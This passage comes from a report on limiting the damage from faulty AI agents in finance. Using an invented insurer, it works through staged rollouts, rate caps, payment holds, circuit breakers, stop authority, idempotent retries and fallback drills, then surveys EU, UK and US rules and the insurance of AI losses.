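Aviation also collects reports of smaller problems through a NASA system that lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report incidents voluntarily. The system keeps their identities confidential and does not punish them, and it now receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. Formal investigation is less reliable. IATA found that countries had properly completed only 63% of the accident reports due for 2019–2023, and 19% in Africa.

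Finance has no public equivalent for AI. HCLTech's *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* found no explicit mention of an AI incident in companies' SEC filings. HCLTech sells technology services, but anyone can check the filings.

Nobody has tested which of these safeguards matters most. The closest evidence from banking is McLemore and Mihov's work on risk management, which used an index of how much authority and independence a bank's risk managers have. Their estimates imply that one standard deviation more AI investment went with losses about 16% higher at banks scoring below the median, and about a third lower at banks scoring above it. If this is right, AI reduces losses at banks with strong risk management. But the index covers only 17 of the 36 banks, and the researchers had to reuse each bank's 2013 score for later years. It also doesn't measure how the banks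 controlled AI in particular.

### Data that would settle the question for AI agents

Comparing average error rates is fairly easy. The insurer could randomly assign claims to the AI system or experienced clerks, as the Swedish trial did with scans, and have experts recheck both groups without knowing who decided each claim. If the system's true error rate were 0.5% and the clerks' 1%, rechecking about 4,700 claims from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The insurer receives that many claims in a day.

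Detecting a difference in the rate of extreme losses takes far more data. Suppose a company doing the work by hand has a disastrous loss once in 50 years on average, and automation doubles that rate. A study would need about 1,150 company-years of records for each way of working to have the same 80% chance of detecting the increase, so no single company can detect it from its own history. Five years of records from 230 automated and 230 manual companies would be enough.

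Companies would therefore have to pool their records, and those records would need details that most loss data lack:

- How many decisions AI agents made, including at companies that had no serious losses.
- Small losses, which fall below today's reporting thresholds but may be where automation saves the most.
- Which losses had the same cause, and the hour when each fault began and when someone noticed it.
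- What people could still check, stop or do by hand at the time.
- Harm to customers. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the customer bears the loss, and the insurer may record a saving.

The Federal Reserve already receives detailed quarterly loss reports from the largest US banks, and could ask them to say whether an AI agent took the action that led to each loss. It would also need to know how much work the agents did, just as aviation safety statistics include flights as well as crashes, because a rising number of AI-related losses could simply mean that banks were using more AI.

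## What limits the damage, and what do rules require?

A fault that gets past the reviewers need not do much harm. The organisation can limit how many cases it reaches, delay its effects until someone has checked those cases, and keep a way to stop the system and repair the damage.

### Starting with a few cases

The invented insurer gave its AI system all 10,000 daily claims at once. In a staged rollout, the insurer would start with 1% of claims, then move to 10% and eventually all of them, as long as the results stayed good. If the system got every decision wrong from nine in the morning until three, there would be 75 wrong decisions at the 1% stage and 7,500 at full scale.

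Rare faults take much longer to appear in a small stage. An example is the fault that sends 1 payment in 2,000 to the wrong bank account, assuming the ten reviewers recognise 40% of the errors they read.

| Share of claims the system decides | Claims reviewers read each day | Average wait for the first catch | Payments misdirected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 (all of them) | 50 working days | 2.5 |
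| 10% | 1,000 (all of them) | 5.5 working days | 3 |
| 100% | 1,600 (16%) | 3.7 working days | 18 |

Reviewers find the fault nine times sooner at the 10% stage than at the 1% stage, and it does about the same harm, because they can read everything at both stages.

Staging a launch is expensive because, while the system decides 10% of the claims, 225 clerks have to handle the rest, at about £54,000 a day. Five days cost £270,000. If errors cost £200 each, the stage would save £1.8 million on a day of total failure, so it pays for itself if the chance of such a day in the first week is above 15%. Staging later updates costs very little, since the old version of the system can handle the other 90%.

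A staged rollout can miss faults that depend on the date or on heavy traffic. Microsoft's faulty fix ran for more than three months before it caused the November 2026 outage.

Regulators do not want to discourage this kind of cautious testing. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has asked how its examiners can distinguish "appropriately controlled experimentation" from unsafe adoption, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

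### Caps on actions per hour

A cap limits how many actions a system may take in an hour, or how much money it may move. Some researchers would tie the cap to the number of outputs that staff can review, but a looser cap is also useful.

The insurer's system normally decides 1,250 claims an hour, so the insurer might set a cap of 1,500 an hour. Suppose a programming loop makes the system send payments at 20,000 an hour, which would add up to 120,000 in six hours. With the cap, it would reach the limit in four and a half minutes, and the insurer could require a person to check the system before it continued.

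The same cap does not limit the damage from a fault that causes errors in ordinary claims at the normal pace. To limit that damage, the insurer would have to set the cap below the normal volume. With a cap of 500 claims an hour, the system would leave 6,000 claims a day undecided, and the insurer would need 150 of its former clerks to handle them.

Caps also tend to rise. If claims triple after a storm, a manager would have good reason to raise the limit for a week and might forget to restore it. A cap on the number of payments still allows one enormous payment, so the insurer would also need to limit the size of each. Both limits have to be able to stop the system, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit could not do.

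### Holding payments for a day

The insurer can release each payment one day after the decision, which restores some of the delay that automation removed. This table compares the controls for a case in which every decision from nine until three leads to a wrong payment and someone notices the fault at three.

| Control | Wrong decisions | Wrong payments sent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,500 | 7,500 | None |
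| Cap of 1,500 an hour | 7,500 | 7,500 | Occasional interruptions on busy days |
| Cap of 500 an hour | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 claims a day need clerks |
| One-day hold | 7,500 | 0 | Every customer waits a day longer |
| Cap of 500 an hour and one-day hold | 3,000 | 0 | Both of the above |

The hold helps much less with faults that take longer than a day to notice. The fault that misdirects five payments a day would send an average of 18 to the wrong account before a reviewer caught one. A one-day hold would reduce this to 13, and a five-day hold to about four.

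The delay mostly hurts customers, because the insurer keeps the money in the meantime. A family without heating can't wait five days for a new boiler, so the insurer would have to exempt urgent claims, which would let some faulty payments through.

A delay also doesn't help if nobody uses it to check for errors, as with Citigroup's $81 trillion entry. Nor does a required signature if the signer doesn't check. Amazon reportedly required its senior engineers to sign off on changes, though the company denies this. Such a rule would work only if the engineers had time to read the changes.

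### Independent reconciliation

During the hold, the insurer's software could check that each payee's name in its records matches the account holder's name at the bank. This would expose many of the misdirected payments without a reviewer having to notice them.

The comparison has to use a separate source. If the AI system writes both the payment file and the ledger, the two will agree even when both are wrong. People also have to investigate the mismatches, many of them harmless, such as a maiden name or a misspelling. If 1 claim in 200 produces a mismatch, the insurer gets 50 a day. At 12 minutes each, they take ten hours, an eighth of the reviewers' combined working day, but every payment gets checked.

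### Automatic stops

An automatic stop, often called a circuit breaker, halts a system when its output looks abnormal. Suppose the insurer normally refuses 10% of claims, or about 125 an hour. The hourly number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11. A circuit breaker that halts the software whenever refusals reach 160 in an hour would do so by mistake once or twice a year.

A fault that made the system refuse everyone would trigger the stop in less than eight minutes. If a fault raised refusals from 10% to 12%, the stop would trigger after about five hours on average, and the system would have wrongly refused about 120 people by then. If a fault made the system pay £500 on water claims instead of £5,000, the stop would never trigger, because the number of refusals would not change.

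The insurer therefore needs several measures, such as the average payment, the share of claims from each town and the number of customers who complain. Each additional measure adds false alarms. Real claims also vary more than chance predicts, since a flood can change every measure at once. After a few false stops, managers may raise the thresholds or switch off the breaker.

An average can also hide the worst cases. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, suggests in its new guidance that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

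### A person who can stop the system

Developers cannot anticipate every fault, so someone has to be able to stop the system when they suspect one. In the earlier example, the system made 625 wrong decisions in the half hour the insurer's managers took to agree to switch it off. Naming one person who may stop the system without asking anyone would avoid most of that delay.

According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a reviewer may need expertise, information and capacity, as well as authority, to halt an action. The reviewer also has to believe that a mistaken stop will not damage their career. An unnecessary stop leaves a visible backlog and an embarrassed manager, whereas nobody can see the losses that a correct stop prevented.

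Covering a system that runs day and night takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall, the chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, said companies will always be tempted to take the people out because running both agents and people costs more.

The stop button can depend on the system that has failed. Eurasia Review gives the example of an organisation that uses one login service for its AI agent, its override and its backup application. If that service fails, staff lose all three. A better design lets staff withdraw the agent's authority to spend while it continues to read records and prepare drafts. A partial stop is also easier to decide on, because less work piles up.

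Some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene. Reid and colleagues list this limit on human oversight among the failures that concern safety researchers. In such cases the named person mostly decides when it is safe to restart.

### Undoing the damage

To undo the effects of a fault, the insurer must know which claims the fault affected. For each claim, it therefore has to keep the documents the system read, the version of the model and prompt, and the action the system took. The insurer can rerun the affected claims once it has fixed the fault.

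Under the OCC's guidance, a bank may respond to an AI failure by identifying everyone affected, assessing how each person was harmed and having someone independent verify that the repair is complete, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The independent check matters because the people making the corrections can repeat the original error, as happened with Britain's underpaid pensions.

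An organisation can easily reverse changes to its own records, but effects outside the organisation are harder to reverse. The insurer can correct a wrong decision in its database in a second, but it has to ask a customer to return an overpayment, and a customer whom it wrongly refused may already have borrowed money for the repair. Organisations may also delete the logs they need to investigate a fault. EU rules will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Michigan's unemployment agency made wrong accusations for 22 months, and an organisation that kept logs for only six months could not reconstruct most of a fault that long.

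### Why restarting can duplicate work

Recovering from an outage carries its own risk, because a system may have no record of which of its actions took effect. Suppose the insurer's connection to its bank fails for ten minutes while 200 payments are in progress. The insurer's system sent an instruction for each payment but received no reply, so the insurer can't tell whether the instruction never reached the bank or the bank paid the customer and the confirmation was lost. If the bank had already made half the payments, resending all 200 instructions would pay 100 customers twice, while abandoning all 200 would leave the other 100 customers unpaid.

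The usual remedy is to make each action idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The insurer attaches a unique reference to each payment, and the bank ignores any instruction whose reference it has already received.

This can fail if the bank keeps references for only a day and the outage lasts two, or if an AI agent treats the unfinished task as new and creates a new reference. The reference should therefore come from the claim number, not from the attempt. The approval may also no longer be valid, for example if a colleague settled the claim with the customer by phone during the outage. Eurasia Review recommends checking the payee's or supplier's records before any retry, and testing this before buying a system. In the test, the buyer asks the vendor to simulate an order that the supplier accepts without sending a confirmation, then checks that exactly one order exists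 after the agent reconnects.

### Manual fallback and drills

The last control is manual fallback, the ability to do the work by hand when the system fails or someone stops it. With only ten reviewers, a realistic fallback would cover only part of the work. The reviewers might decide only urgent claims, while the insurer paid a small advance to all other customers with valid policies.

National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to include AI failures in business continuity tests and in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an imagined emergency. It gives no evidence that these reduce losses. Most of the evidence that practice helps is indirect, such as the case of the accountants who lost a skill they had stopped using. Airlines regularly make pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but nobody can say how much of the improvement in flight safety comes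 from that.

A tabletop exercise can show that nobody knows the password for the backup system, but not how many claims ten people can decide by hand. To measure that, the insurer would need a live drill, perhaps once a quarter, in which the reviewers decide 400 claims without seeing the system's answers. They would read no samples that day, so they would miss about six errors worth £1,280, but the insurer could compare 400 independent decisions with the system's. If people and the system each get 1% wrong, they should disagree on about eight claims. A much larger number would suggest that the reviewers or the system are making more errors than that.

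### Planted test errors

Organizations can test their fallback with drills and their reviewers with planted errors. Airport security has the longest experience with planted errors, through a method called threat-image projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of real bags, software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb. If the screener raises the alarm, a message explains that the threat was artificial. The airport can count how many planted threats each screener finds.

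It is much easier to show that planted tests measure screeners' performance than that they improve it, because nobody knows how many real weapons screeners miss. Medical studies suggest the same distinction. Planted scans showed how many cancers radiologists missed but did not improve detection in breast screening.

If the insurer planted 20 wrong decisions a day, they would take up one of the team's 80 hours of reading. In a month the team would see 400, enough to measure its catch rate to within about 5 percentage points. Each reviewer would see only 40, which gives a margin of about 15 points, so managers who judged individuals on a month's results would mostly be rewarding luck.

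Planted errors could also make reviewers expect errors, which should weaken the prevalence effect, but this would require planting far more of them. To raise the share of wrong claims in the reviewers' pile from 1% to 10%, the insurer would have to plant about 145 a day, which would take up 9% of review time. Reviewers would probably also question more correct claims.

American Banker describes a similar proposal by consultant Leigh Coney, who would share the results anonymously with the team. Coney also recommends asking reviewers how confident they are, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. Nobody in the article reports having tested this.

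The method can test only for the kinds of error an organisation has already thought of. Reviewers may also learn what planted errors look like. The insurer could avoid this by reusing real mistakes from past claims. It would also need a reliable way to remove the planted errors that reviewers miss, or it would send out wrong payments.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most explicit law on human oversight. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who receives public benefits or assess people's creditworthiness. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them have separate duties.

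Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Awareness is weak protection, though. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false alert were sure afterwards that they would never do so.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use such a system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the authorities. Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law.

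The Act sets the number of reviewers in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical feature, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border work. Otherwise organisations can decide their own staffing, so ten reviewers for 10,000 decisions would not in itself break the rule. A regulator could still argue from the word "necessary" that ten were too few.

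None of these duties apply yet. Those for most high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Those for AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts start on August 2, 2028 (CADE, *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*).

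Even then, the Act would probably not cover the invented insurer's system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices and assessing risk for life and health insurance, but not deciding home insurance claims. It would cover a system like Michigan's, which decided whether people could keep their unemployment benefits.

### Financial rules in the EU and UK

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, aims to keep their technology running and restore it when it fails. Companies must set alert thresholds, keep backups, report major incidents and test their recovery plans at least once a year. After an incident they must check and reconcile their data, which directly addresses duplicated payments. They also need a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. EU authorities supervise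 the most important technology suppliers.

The law is better suited to outages than to wrong answers. If the insurer's system is online with its data intact but misreads the clause on burst pipes, staff may not recognise this as a technology incident. The law requires companies to devote "sufficient resources" to spotting anomalies but doesn't specify how many staff they need.

Since 2022, the UK's Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority have required banks, larger insurers and some other companies to identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption that customers or the financial system could tolerate. Since March 2025, companies have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible situations, and they must run tests to show that they can.

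This rule comes closest to setting a minimum capacity, though indirectly. Suppose the insurer promises to settle urgent claims within two days even if its system fails, and 5% of claims are urgent. Those 500 claims a day would take 100 hours of work, which would require 13 people. Its ten reviewers would fall further behind every day, so the insurer would have to hire three more, simplify the urgent cases or admit that it could not meet its own limit. However, the rule covers the capacity to do the work during a disruption, not the capacity to check it on an ordinary day.

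Since 2025, a separate UK regime has allowed the Treasury to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators can then require those suppliers to test their resilience and report incidents. Banks and insurers that use these suppliers remain responsible for their own services.

### Guidance for US banks

US regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, covers testing, validation, monitoring and suppliers' products. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

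The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules and is not based on statistical or economic theory, so it probably would not cover a fault like Knight Capital's.

The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence", the government's new term. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. By this standard, a simple program that can send money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). Its examples of critical uses include real-time credit decisions.

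For AI agents, the framework points to rate limits, circuit breakers, tested fallback processes and procedures for compensating customers. According to National Law Review, the framework also warns that oversight may not work if reviewers have to approve too much or have too little time to intervene. It doesn't specify how many approvals are too many.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that most of its language describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Examiners can still ask banks difficult questions. In October, Reuters reported that the three main US bank regulators were already asking banks how they limit AI agents and how they would shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

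| Rules | Main controls | Binding? | Minimum number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Trained overseers, a way to stop the system, logs, suspension | Yes, from December 2027 | Two, for remote biometric identification only |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Alerts, backups, reconciliation, yearly recovery tests, exit plans | Yes | None |
| UK operational resilience rules | Limits on disruption, scenario tests | Yes | None, but the limits imply some staff for fallback |
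| US model guidance, April 2026 | Testing, validation, monitoring | No | None |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Rate limits, automatic stops, tested fallback, repair for customers | No | None, but examiners may consider capacity |

### Do oversight rules work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In Green's view, people cannot reliably do what these rules expect, so the rules give false reassurance and governments adopt flawed systems that they would otherwise have had to justify. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line worker who approved the decision instead of the officials who chose the system. Green would require government agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before using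 the algorithm, and to open that evidence to public review.

Michigan's experience supports part of this, since the unemployment agency later rejected almost half of the fraud accusations that staff had some part in. More recently, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

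The best reply to Green is that oversight does more than correct individual decisions. The insurer's reviewers correct few errors, but they read 200 claims an hour. If the system began to get every claim wrong, they would recognise about 80 wrong decisions in the first hour, even at a catch rate of 40%. Reviewers who are bad at finding rare mistakes can still notice a widespread failure, but one of them needs the authority to stop it. This defence does not cover faults that affect few people or look normal.

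Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective only if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They recommend several layers of it, from people who correct single outputs to people who watch for patterns over weeks, and say it needs time and resources to succeed. A regulator could apply this by asking for evidence instead of job titles. The insurer would have to report how many planted errors its reviewers caught last quarter and how long it took to stop the system in its last drill. Neither the AI Act nor the OCC's framework requires those figures, although an organisation that already runs the tests could supply them easily.

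### Who pays for what remains

Companies usually insure against losses they cannot prevent, but insurers are becoming wary of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage and that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is large partly because there were few such lawsuits in 2021.

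In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude liabilities from AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for many US policies, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

Insurers worry most about receiving many claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could cope with a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars at one company, but not with a mistake by one AI supplier that led to thousands of losses.

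Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each of which has a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs £1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays an average of £10 million a year, and about £19 million in the worst year in 200. If all 1,000 companies rent the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is still £10 million, but the insurer owes £1 billion in the worst year in 200. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive such a year. Charging each company £10,000 would cover the insurer's average losses in both cases, but it would need about 50 times as much money in the second case to pay the claims from that year.

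The simplest response for insurers is to exclude AI, which leaves the loss with the company that automated its work or with its customers. Insurers could instead limit the total they pay for any single cause, or offer cheaper cover to companies that cap their systems' actions, hold payments and can show that their fallback works. Capping each company's system would make each claim smaller, but a shared supplier's fault could still reach all 1,000 companies on the same day.
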